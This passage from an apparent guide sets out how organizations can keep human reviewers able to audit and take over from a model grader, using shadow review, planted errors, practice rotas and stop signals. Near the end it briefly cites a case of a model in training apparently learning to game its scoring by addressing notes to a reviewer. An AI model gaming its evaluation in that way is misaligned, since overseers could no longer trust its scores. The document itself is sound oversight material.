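If reviewers can see the grader's verdicts, the audit may make the grader look better than it is. In a typical month, the company's sample of 1,000 would contain about eight bad answers that the grader had approved. If reviewers trust the grader and approve four of those eight, the measured miss rate halves and agreement between people and the grader rises. Hiding the verdicts may not be enough, because reviewers can often guess them if flagged answers arrive first or have a suspicious phrase highlighted.

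An audit does little good if nobody acts on its findings. Bodkin and colleagues warn that competition could lead companies to weaken their audits, and that managers may press internal auditors not to delay a release. It helps to decide on the response before the results arrive. The billing company could rule that if an audit of 1,000 answers finds 15 or more bad ones that the grader approved, the grader may no longer decide refund cases alone. At the usual rate of eight misses per audit, chance would trigger this rule about one month in 70. If the miss rate tripled, the rule would have a 97 percent chance of detecting the change in the first full month.

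The company should also trace each serious error back through its checks. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for retrospectives that record how much human and automated review each defect received and how long the defect took to find. Retrospectives come too late to prevent the errors they examine, but if most serious errors had passed a human reviewer as well as the grader, the company would know that its reserve needs attention too.

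## Rotation and minimum practice

A reserve audit also gives reviewers practice, but organizations choose the audit's size for statistical reasons. The billing company's audit of 50 answers a day gives each of its five reviewers about ten hours of practice a month. Split among 30 people, it would give each less than two hours. A company that wants its staff to keep their reviewing skills has to plan practice separately, usually through rotation, in which staff take scheduled turns at unaided review. The main difficulty is deciding how much practice they need.

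### How quickly unused skills fade

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies on skill decay. They found that people lose skills they don't use, and lose them faster in cognitive tasks and tasks judged on accuracy than in physical ones, according to a summary by Gan and Gan. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later analysis of workplace training, also found more decay after longer breaks and in tasks with greater cognitive demands.

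Tatel (2023) points out in the dissertation *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* that earlier reviews relied mainly on breaks of days or weeks. Breaks at work can last much longer. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which grew out of that dissertation, used 1,344 measurements from 457 reports to estimate how skill loss grows over time. People who stopped using a skill lost half their training gains after about 6.5 months in studies that measured accuracy, and after about 13 months in studies that measured speed. A reviewer who still works quickly after a break may therefore have become less accurate.

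These figures are only a rough guide for reviewers. The analysis covers skills that involve movement, and Tatel excluded tests in which people only had to recognize a right answer or describe a procedure, so judging a refund answer would not have qualified. Reviewers might forget faster, since cognitive skills seem to fade sooner. But they might also forget more slowly, since many have years of experience and the studies followed people from the end of their training. The figures also describe complete disuse, so they suggest when people need a refresher but not the minimum regular practice needed to prevent the loss.

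People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, though the evidence on how fast is mixed. ICAO's *RASG-PA Safety Advisory 10B* (2024), guidance from a regional aviation safety group, cites research in which pilots' flying skill returned to as much as 75 percent of proficiency within five minutes of practice. But pilots can see at once on their instruments that the aircraft is drifting, and a reviewer gets no such signal after approving a bad answer. Tatel also cites research in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore soldiers' skill at operating tank guns and missile launchers.

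Reviewers who relearn quickly improve during a test, which can distort the result. The billing company could score the two halves of the test separately. If the halves are equally difficult and a reviewer does much better on the second, that reviewer may need only a short warm-up before taking over from the grader.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots are among the best-studied professionals whose routine work has been automated. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows how to steer), and then by hand without it.

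The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During the arrival phase, they stayed on course in 47 of 48 tasks without the autopilot or flight director, although only two of the 16 said they practised this even sometimes. They did much worse when the researchers took away the computer that handles navigation. None had been practising navigation without it, and only one completed the flight without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Nearly all could still operate the older navigation equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

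The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and made the altimeter give false readings. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared the reading with the other altimeters. Twelve strayed from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not checked. A reviewer could fail in the same way by noticing that an answer is odd but approving it without opening the contract. Practice should therefore include following up a suspicion, which takes longer than deciding whether an answer looks right.

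Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the flights made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might keep their cognitive skills by actively following what the automation does. The correlation doesn't establish this, because people who concentrate well may also navigate better. The researchers also doubt that people can be trained to watch a system closely when it rarely fails. An organization with a reliable model grader therefore has a reason to schedule unaided work instead of asking staff to pay more attention to the grader's verdicts.

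The study did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so it shows which skills were weak but not how much the pilots had lost. The paper also describes an older experiment that supports the same distinction. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots retained well-learned hand control, but their memory for procedures and awareness of position deteriorated significantly.

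Hand-flying skill may fade more than these studies suggest. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. Casner and colleagues relied on volunteers, who may be more skilled than average, and counted only fairly large deviations.

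*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, a smaller study by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, gives a sense of how much practice is involved. It compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers.

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average flight hours in career | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
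| Strayed outside licensing limits | 25.9% | 6.7% |

The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. All the pilots had four simulator sessions a year, but the captains' latest sessions had focused on decision-making and the first officers' on manual flying. Any of these differences could have contributed. The larger study compared captains and first officers within both fleets, which makes age and rank less likely explanations, but pilots were not randomly assigned to short or long flights.

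Pilots may not notice their own decline. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen reported that 30 airline pilots flew basic manoeuvres below the standard for their licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, pilots in Gillen's research had rated their skills higher than their simulator performance showed. An organization that offers practice only to reviewers who ask for it may therefore miss some who need it.

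### What regulators require

US reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in that role every quarter to keep an active licence, according to the federal rules in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning. Those hours must include a full plant tour and the handovers between shifts, so the operator also catches up on what has changed.

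Besides requiring a certain number of hours, the rules require operators to take an operating test every year and practise certain events annually, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. Operators must practise others, including a stuck control rod, every two years. They can use a simulator for events they cannot safely create in the plant. The test results determine who needs retraining.

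eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires US airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the preceding 90 days, either in flight or in a simulator. Pilots who miss the minimum must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. FLYING's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes requalifying in a simulator as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights.

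The US minimum of three landings is low. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck and colleagues' study averaged about ten in 90 days, and a quarter of them still flew outside the licensing limits. The rule also requires no manual flying between takeoff and landing, when automation does most of the flying.

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. Three years later it did not know whether they had done so, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). The FAA estimated that automation was in use 90 percent of the time in flight, but it had no method for determining how often pilots flew manually. An organization that encourages unaided review without tracking it could likewise not know whether it happens.

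The FAA's later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends practices to airlines rather than requiring a fixed number of hours. A safety alert from the FAA (2022) the same month advises against quotas for manual flying, such as 10 hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The nuclear regulator has also moved away from a single number for new kinds of plant. Under eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, each operator of an advanced reactor must propose, for the regulator's approval, its own programme for keeping staff proficient and restoring their proficiency after a lapse. Older plants still had the shift minimum in August 2026.

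A tailored practice programme makes sense if somebody competent reviews it. Most organizations with model graders have no regulator to do this, and a manager who can set any amount of practice may set very little. These organizations may do better to choose a specific minimum amount of practice, publish it internally and revise it when they have test results.

### A rota for 30 reviewers

Suppose an online marketplace uses a model grader to approve product listings. It still employs 30 people who used to check listings and now work mostly in customer service. The marketplace schedules each of them for one three-hour session of unaided review a week.

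This takes 360 hours a month, or about 2.3 full-time posts at 156 working hours each. At 30 listings an hour, the group reviews 10,800 listings a month. The table shows how the staffing and the amount of practice change with the number of hours, if 1 percent of listings are bad.

| Hours per person each month | Total hours | Full-time posts | Listings reviewed | Bad listings each person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
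| 4 | 120 | 0.8 | 3,600 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 360 | 2.3 | 10,800 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 600 | 3.8 | 18,000 | 6.0 |

The 10,800 reviews can also serve as a reserve audit if a computer draws the listings at random and hides the grader's verdicts. They would measure the share of bad listings to within about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a sample of 1,000. The marketplace may already be paying for some of these reviews for its audit, which would reduce the extra cost of the rota.

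Settling the doubtful cases takes more staff time. If reviewers catch 60 percent of bad listings and wrongly flag 5 percent of good ones, they will flag about 600 a month. A senior colleague who spends five minutes on each needs another 50 hours a month, which brings the total to about 2.6 posts. Rechecking some of the approved listings would add to that.

The last column of the table shows a weakness of practising on random cases. A reviewer with 12 hours a month sees fewer than four bad listings and spends almost all of the time confirming that good listings are good. If the marketplace gave eight of those hours to random listings and four to a practice set in which half the listings are bad, each reviewer would see more than 60 bad listings a month. The practice set could contain past cases with settled answers or planted errors. The marketplace would have to leave the practice set out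 of its audit figures, which would then be based on 7,200 random listings and be only slightly less precise.

During a failure, the 30 reviewers could together check about 5,400 listings a day if each had six productive hours. But customer service would lose 30 people, perhaps while sellers were calling about delayed listings. The marketplace needs to decide beforehand who would do their ordinary work, or its real review capacity will be much lower than this estimate.

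### Choosing the minimum

The number of people in the rota should depend on how many cases would need review during a failure. The marketplace could divide the same 360 hours among ten people instead of 30, giving each 36 hours a month. They would probably be better reviewers, but they could check only 1,800 listings a day, and each departure would remove a tenth of the reserve. If the marketplace can hold most new listings for a week and needs to check only the urgent ones, the smaller group may be better.

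Test results should determine how many hours each person practices. The minimum is the amount that keeps unaided detection above the organization's target by enough to cover the skill people will lose before new training takes effect. An organization without test results has to start with a guess, such as twelve hours a month. That is 36 hours a quarter, about three-fifths of what a reactor operator must work. The comparison doesn't justify the figure, because reactor operators do a very different job and have automation to help them during their shifts.

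How the hours are spread may matter as much as the total. The marketplace could save on scheduling by giving each reviewer one 36-hour block every quarter, but this would leave gaps of about 12 weeks. *Procedural skill retention and decay* gives a rate at which accuracy declines, and at that rate people lose almost a quarter of their training gains after three months without using the skill. Short weekly sessions avoid such gaps, although a reviewer may spend part of each one getting back into the work.

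Hours also don't show which cases a person has seen. The marketplace could borrow from the nuclear rules and list the errors that every reviewer must handle at least once a year, such as counterfeit medicines or forged safety certificates. Few of these would turn up in a random sample, so the marketplace would have to schedule them.

A practice minimum needs a consequence for missing it. If a reviewer misses a quarter, the marketplace could stop counting them in its reserve until they have worked alongside an experienced colleague and passed a test. Without a consequence, managers will cancel sessions whenever customer service is busy, and the reserve will still list 30 people while fewer of them can do the job.

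### How practice can fail to maintain skill

Reviewers can complete all their practice hours and still get the wrong kind of practice. In Casner and colleagues' study, 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay sharp, but kept the flight director on. The researchers thought this probably wasn't enough to maintain the pilots' skill at reading the instruments, because the flight director still showed them how to steer. Reviewers get much the same help if they can't see the grader's verdict but can see the phrases it highlighted.

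Staff can also fill their practice hours with easy cases. If they choose what to review, they may prefer short listings in familiar categories. Managers may also keep difficult cases away from people who are out of practice, since a wrong decision could do harm. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA, recommends that airlines formally assess the risks of practising manual flying on real flights. The marketplace can reduce the risk of practising on real listings by having the reviewer decide first, then holding any approval until the grader has also checked the listing.

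Even practice on difficult cases may not carry over to new ones. Pilots who had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in training did no better in the simulated failures than those who had not. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures. A practice set that the marketplace reuses every quarter would have the same problem, because reviewers would remember the answers.

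Feedback is probably more important for reviewers than for pilots. A reviewer who misses a forged certificate every week for a year, and is never told, is practising the mistake. The marketplace should tell reviewers what they missed and what they wrongly flagged, ideally within days, while they still remember why they made the decision. This is another reason to pay for a senior colleague's time.

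Rotation also can't maintain a skill that people never had. Casner and colleagues warn that their advice assumes pilots have already mastered manual flying, and that reduced initial training could invalidate their findings. If the marketplace fills vacancies in its rota with people who have only worked alongside the grader, 12 hours a month of unaided review may teach them very little. The marketplace should test newcomers without the grader before they join, and give beginner training to those who fail. Counting them as experienced reviewers would hide the same shortage that the translation department faced when it replaced retiring translators with post-editors.

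### Testing whether the hours are enough

No trials appear to have varied how much unaided practice reviewers of AI output get and then measured what they can still catch. The aviation and nuclear evidence that Gan and Gan reviewed does not establish how much practice is enough either. In the Polish colonoscopy study, detection fell among endoscopists who still did far more unaided work than most rotas would provide, so even plenty of practice may not be enough.

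The marketplace could run a small trial without adding review time. It could randomly assign ten people to 4 hours a month, ten to 12 and ten to 20, which adds up to the same 360 hours as giving all 30 people 12. It would test everyone without the grader at the start and again after six months, using new cases each time.

With 100 bad and 100 good listings in each test, such a trial would reliably detect only a large difference, such as one group still catching 50 percent of errors while another had fallen to 33 percent. If the groups did about equally well, the marketplace therefore could not conclude that 4 hours were enough. It could extend the trial for another six months or pool its results with other companies doing similar work. If the 4-hour group had clearly declined, the marketplace would have evidence for a higher minimum and should move those ten people to longer hours before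 relying on them again.

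## Shadow review and planted errors

Scheduled practice does little for reviewers who spend it agreeing with the grader. In shadow review, people judge the same cases as the grader without seeing its verdicts, while the grader still decides the outcomes. The organization can also plant known errors among the cases to see whether reviewers catch them.

### How shadow review works

The billing company could use the following steps for a random sample of its chatbot's answers:

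1. A reviewer reads the answer and the customer's contract, without the grader's verdict, score or highlighting, and decides whether the answer is acceptable.
2. The system saves this decision, along with the reason for it, what the reviewer would do about the answer and how sure they are. Nobody can change it afterwards.
3. The system reveals the grader's verdict. The reviewer may change their mind, but the system stores the new decision separately.
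4. If the first decision differs from the grader's, a third person settles the case without knowing which verdict came from the grader. This person also rechecks a random share of the cases on which the two agreed.

The first decision measures how well the reviewer finds errors unaided, and the second shows how the reviewer responds to the grader. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on workers' use of AI recommendations, collected answers in the same order. If workers see a recommendation first and then agree with it, nobody can tell whether they would have reached the same answer alone.

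Asking reviewers what they would do can reveal deference that a verdict alone would not show. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors assessed breast images with a language model's risk estimates, some of which were wrong. Even when the trainees chose the right diagnostic category, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow a wrong estimate in 19.4 percent of cases.

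The grader shouldn't see the reviewer's decision either, because earlier scores can sway a language model, as *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns.

### What people miss when they see the AI's verdict

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard categories with help from what they believed was an AI system. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

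| | Radiologists | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps probably overstate the problem in ordinary practice. Sánchez points out that real systems are wrong far less often and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The radiologists also never read the mammograms without suggestions, so the study can't show how many of the 12 they would have read correctly on their own.

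Experience may protect people from AI errors better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy vessel, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63 percent.

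A model grader does the most damage when it approves something bad, so studies of cases where an AI fails to flag a problem are more relevant. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which ten readers examined 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with AI. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with AI. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at these cases slightly less closely with AI. But when the AI wrongly marked a healthy case, they correctly cleared it more often than they had unaided.

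People also defer to language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

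In an older experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. Training on automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions from an automated aid, but no better at noticing problems the aid had failed to report. Crews missed as many of these problems as individuals did, so adding a second reviewer who also sees the grader's approval may achieve little.

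### Whether it helps to judge first

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. For meals where the AI identified the wrong ingredient, 49 percent of people working without AI picked the right one, compared with 8 percent of those who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately.

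Other participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, ask for it, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, 27 percent of them picked the right ingredient, still well below 49 percent, and the three designs did not differ significantly. Overall, these participants did as well as people who saw the suggestion immediately. Some people who decided first presumably gave up a correct answer afterwards, so the billing company should keep the first decision unchanged.

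Experts may be more stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight had to make a provisional diagnosis first. The eight confirmed 65 percent of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 71 percent for the eleven. When the eight saw that the AI disagreed with a provisional diagnosis, they changed it only about 5 percent of the time.

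This independence had little effect on accuracy. On the findings with the most reliable answers, radiologists who judged first were right 66 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 percent for the others. When the AI was right, the figures were 94 and 96 percent. The AI was more accurate than either group, so the radiologists who stuck to their first diagnosis often rejected good advice.

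Confidence could explain some of the difference between the two experiments. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people rated their confidence in their first answer on a five-point scale. Each extra point reduced the odds that they would switch to the AI's answer by 42 percent. This analysis covered only 27 people, and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

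One trial with a language model even favoured showing the AI's answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 designed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But the first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points.

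An organization that wants the best joint decision may therefore do better to show the AI's verdict first. But shadow review is meant to measure how well people perform without the AI, and only the doctors who answered first provided that measure, scoring 75 percent.

The trial also supports hiding people's answers from the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3 percent of the time when it had not.

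### How the cost compares with approving the grader's output

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's verdict may not take much longer than those who review it carefully with the verdict in view. The veterinary radiologists spent an average of about 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case and the others took 631, a difference that could be due to chance.

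Checking an AI's output can even take longer than doing the task without AI. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. In the main dataset, people without AI took 54 seconds per excerpt, while those who saw GPT-4's suggested labels took between 66 and 79 seconds. They spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

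The suggestions also shifted people's labels towards the model's. Schroeder and colleagues found that the model appeared more accurate when scored against these labels than against labels people had made alone. This is one more reason to hide the grader's verdicts in an audit.

Approving answers takes much less time if reviewers only glance at each case. Suppose 1,000 billing answers include 50 bad ones, and the grader approves ten of the bad ones. Suppose also that a glance takes one minute and a full check takes three. If the billing reviewers behave like the readers in the eye-tracking study, they will find about seven of the ten when they judge alone and about four when they can see the grader's approval.

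| | Approving the grader's output | Shadow review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | 17 hours | 50 hours |
| Third person's time | None | 8 hours |
| Bad answers found, of the ten the grader approved | 4 | 7 |

The third person's time assumes five minutes for each of about 90 disagreements, most of them false alarms by the reviewer or the grader. Shadow review takes 41 extra hours to find three more errors, and only after customers have received the answers. It would be a poor way to check every answer, but using it on a sample gives reviewers practice working unaided and lets the company measure their skill.

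### Estimating what both missed

Shadow review also lets the company estimate how many errors both the reviewer and the grader missed. Suppose the reviewer finds 40 errors in one batch and the grader finds 50, with 30 in common. Together they have found 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 different errors.

The grader found 30 of the reviewer's 40 errors, or 75 percent. If it also finds 75 percent of all errors, its 50 must be 75 percent of the total:

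total errors = 40 × 50 ÷ 30 ≈ 67

About seven errors therefore went unseen. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. With numbers this small, and allowing only for chance, anywhere from zero to about 14 errors could plausibly have gone unseen.

The company has to remove false alarms before calculating the estimate. If the reviewer had also wrongly flagged ten good answers and nobody had removed them, the estimate would rise to 50 × 50 ÷ 30 ≈ 83.

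A bigger problem is that the method assumes the two make unrelated mistakes. Suppose the batch contains another 33 errors that both miss because they rely on the same outdated refund terms. The counts of 40, 50 and 30 don't change, so the estimate is still 67, even though the batch contains 100 errors and both missed 40 of them.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the reviewer learned the work from the grader. In the table, the grader finds 60 of the 100 errors in a batch, and two reviewers each find 50. One reviewer works independently, while the other has spent years reading the grader's verdicts and looks for the same things it does.

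| | Independent reviewer | Reviewer who learned from the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found by both | 30 | 45 |
| Errors found by at least one | 80 | 65 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 67 |
| Estimated unseen errors | 20 | 2 |
| Actual unseen errors | 20 | 35 |

The second reviewer agrees with the grader more, so the checking looks almost complete even though more than a third of the errors got through. If the reviewer and the grader instead tended to find different errors, the estimate would be too high.

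The company can detect this problem by counting how many planted errors both miss. If both miss more than they would if their mistakes were unrelated, the company should treat its estimate of unseen errors as a minimum. Rechecking a random sample of the answers both approved can uncover shared blind spots that nobody thought to test.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. In 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar pattern in breast screening. Radiologists missed 12 percent of cancers in a test set where half the cases were cancers, and 30 percent when the researchers slipped the same cases into ordinary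 work.

A reviewer who has seen hundreds of harmless cases in a row tends to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before flagging an error. This mainly changes the reviewer's threshold, so the share of errors caught can fall while d′, which measures how well the reviewer distinguishes errors from harmless cases, stays about the same. The effect may be weaker for text than for images, since a reviewer usually reads a short answer to the end.

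As a grader improves, fewer of the cases it approves are bad, which makes the problem worse for anyone who checks them. An AI that sorts the work can have the opposite effect by grouping bad cases together. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a reading list with an unusually high share of cancers may shift a radiologist's threshold without the radiologist noticing. For the same reason, the marketplace's reviewers will probably catch a larger share of the bad listings in a practice set where half are bad than in their ordinary queue.

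### Artificial threats in airport screening

Airports use threat image projection to deal with rare targets. Software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the screener sees a message that the threat was artificial and checks the bag again without it. If the screener misses it, a message appears about the miss. The system records the results, which give the airport a detection rate for each screener.

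This approach has some experimental support. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues reported that several attempts to stop people from missing rare targets had failed, but that interrupting the search with short bursts of frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. People then kept a better threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. However, airports usually scatter their artificial threats through the day, so the experiment doesn't test exactly what they do.

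It is harder to show that artificial threats help screeners catch real ones. Real bombs are too rare for an airport to compare detection rates with and without the system. Screeners' scores may also rise because they learn to recognize the stored pictures. A high score is therefore good evidence that a screener is paying attention, but weaker evidence that they would notice an unfamiliar weapon.

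### Rules for planting errors

Planted errors should resemble the ones the organization fears. Gan and Gan note that planted errors show only how well reviewers detect the kinds planted, and recommend putting them in cases that someone has otherwise verified. The marketplace could copy a listing it knows to be good and replace the safety certificate with a forgery modelled on a real one. It can then compare how often reviewers catch planted forgeries with how often they catch real ones that the grader flagged. If they catch 90 percent of the planted forgeries but only half of the real ones, the planted ones are too easy.

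Reviewers should know that the marketplace plants errors, but not when or where. Somebody outside the team should prepare the errors and give different ones to different people, so that a reviewer who spots one can't warn the rest. Small details, such as a seller account created that morning, can give a planted error away. Before using a batch, the marketplace can mix it with real bad listings and ask a colleague to guess which are planted. If the colleague does much better than chance, the batch needs more work.

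The right rate of planted errors depends on whether the marketplace wants to measure its reviewers as a group or individually. Each of its 30 reviewers checks about 360 listings a month, of which 3.6 are bad. Planting seven more per reviewer each month would add 14 minutes to each person's work and raise the share of bad listings from 1 to about 3 percent. After one month, the marketplace could measure the group's detection rate on planted errors to within about 7 percentage points. For one reviewer, the margin of error would still be about 15 points after six months, so the marketplace could spot only a serious problem.

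A higher rate of planted errors gives faster results but also makes reviewers more alert than they would be in ordinary work. If the marketplace stops planting errors when the grader fails, its reviewers may become less alert just when it depends on them. It should keep planting errors at about the same rate during a failure.

Because the marketplace knows where it planted errors, the system can give reviewers feedback, including what gave the error away, as soon as it has saved their decision. The marketplace should use the results to choose training. It should avoid punishing single misses, because that would encourage reviewers to flag everything.

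Finally, no planted error may reach a customer. The marketplace should plant copies that its system cannot publish, whatever the reviewer and the grader decide. If a reviewer tries to report a planted forgery to the police or contact the seller, the system should first reveal that the listing was planted. At the end of each day, someone should confirm that the number of planted listings removed equals the number inserted. The marketplace must also keep planted listings out of its audit figures and the grader's training data.

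### When reviewers stop trying

The main weakness of shadow review is that the reviewers' verdicts change nothing. A reviewer who knows the grader has already decided a case has little reason to open the contract. The errors reviewers miss would then look like lost skill, and the practice would do little to maintain their skills.

One remedy is to make people feel responsible, as Dratsch suggested for radiologists in a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The evidence is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make airline pilots feel accountable in a simulator, but this had no significant effect on their performance. A later analysis of the pilots' self-reports linked feeling accountable to better checking. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so the link doesn't show that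 an organization can create the effect. However, a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that accountability improved performance, according to a thesis by Wilkins.

The billing company can give shadow verdicts some effect. When the third person confirms an error in an answer that the grader approved, the company can correct the answer for the customer and let the reviewer who found the error know. It can also mix shadow cases with cases that the reviewer's verdict decides, without telling the reviewer which are which.

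The company should also watch for falling effort. Reviewers who start to finish much faster and flag less may be getting better at the work or paying less attention, and planted errors help to distinguish the two. An announced test then shows whether an inattentive reviewer still has the skill. If someone catches 60 percent of errors in the test but only 30 percent of similar planted errors in shadow review, they need a reason to try harder more than they need retraining. In a real failure, their detection rate would probably fall between the two figures, and a cautious company would plan for the lower one until it had seen them decide real cases.

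## How to take checking back from a model grader

Shadow reviews and tests measure how well an organization's people can check cases without the grader. When the grader fails, someone still has to notice, decide which cases those people check first, and build a larger team while new cases keep arriving. Suppose the online marketplace from the earlier examples receives 50,000 new listings a day and its grader decides almost all of them.

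### Signals that should trigger a takeover

Gan and Gan calculate the reserve for a failure the organization has recognized. An offline grader is easy to notice, but one that has started to approve forged safety certificates still returns its verdicts on time. The marketplace should therefore decide in advance which signals will make it step in.

| Signal | Usual level | Level at which the marketplace acts |
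|---|---|---|
| Bad listings the grader catches in a monthly test of 200 | 160 | Fewer than 148 |
| Successful appeals among the 400 that sellers make each week | 80 | 105 or more |
| Listings published without a verdict | None | Any |
| Listings of a kind absent from the grader's tests | None | Any |

The 200 test listings are adjudicated cases, meaning people have decided the right answers independently of the grader. They should come from random audits, buyers' complaints and planted errors. Using listings that the grader flagged in ordinary work would make the test useless, because the grader has already caught them. If the grader catches 80 percent of bad listings, the result would fall below 148 by chance about once in five years. If its true rate fell to 70 percent, each test would have an 88 percent chance of triggering action.

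Appeals arrive every week, so they can reveal wrongful rejections sooner. At a 20 percent success rate, chance would produce 105 or more successful appeals in a week less than once in ten years. If the rate rose to 30 percent, the marketplace would have a 95 percent chance of noticing in the first week. This works only if people decide the appeals. If the grader rules on appeals against its own verdicts, it may repeat its mistakes, and the number of successful appeals will stay low.

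Missing verdicts are easy to overlook because the work carries on without them. Gan and Gan point out that code can compile even when an automated scanner has failed to analyse it. The marketplace should compare the number of verdicts with the number of listings every hour and hold any listing that has no verdict.

The last signal, a new kind of listing or a new underlying model, needs no measurement. If the marketplace starts selling used car parts, the grader's existing test scores don't measure how well it judges them, so people should check those listings until it has passed a test on them. When the supplier replaces the underlying model, the grader is again untested on every kind of listing.

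Some failures will take forms that no rule covers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company noticed a model in training addressing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company saw this as a sign that the model was learning to game its scoring and undid three days of training. Reviewers at the marketplace should likewise be able to raise an alarm because something looks odd, before they can measure it.

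### Who can stop the grader

The marketplace needs a named duty manager, with deputies for nights and weekends, who can withdraw the grader from some or all listings. The manager shouldn't need permission from the team whose targets depend on fast publication. Restarting the grader should require a second person from outside that team. These rules make stopping easier than restarting because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than leaving a faulty grader running. Holding all listings for two hours delays about 4,200, while a grader that fails unnoticed for two months decides three million.

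A deadline keeps an alert from going unanswered. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced monitoring tools designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. If staff cannot resolve the alert in that time, the tools automatically pause the activity. The marketplace could similarly stop the grader from approving its riskiest listings if the duty manager hasn't responded to an alert within an hour.

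The duty manager also needs the authority to call in the marketplace's reserve reviewers. Most of them work in customer service, and if their usual managers can refuse to release them, the marketplace may have almost no reserve on a busy day.

### The first days

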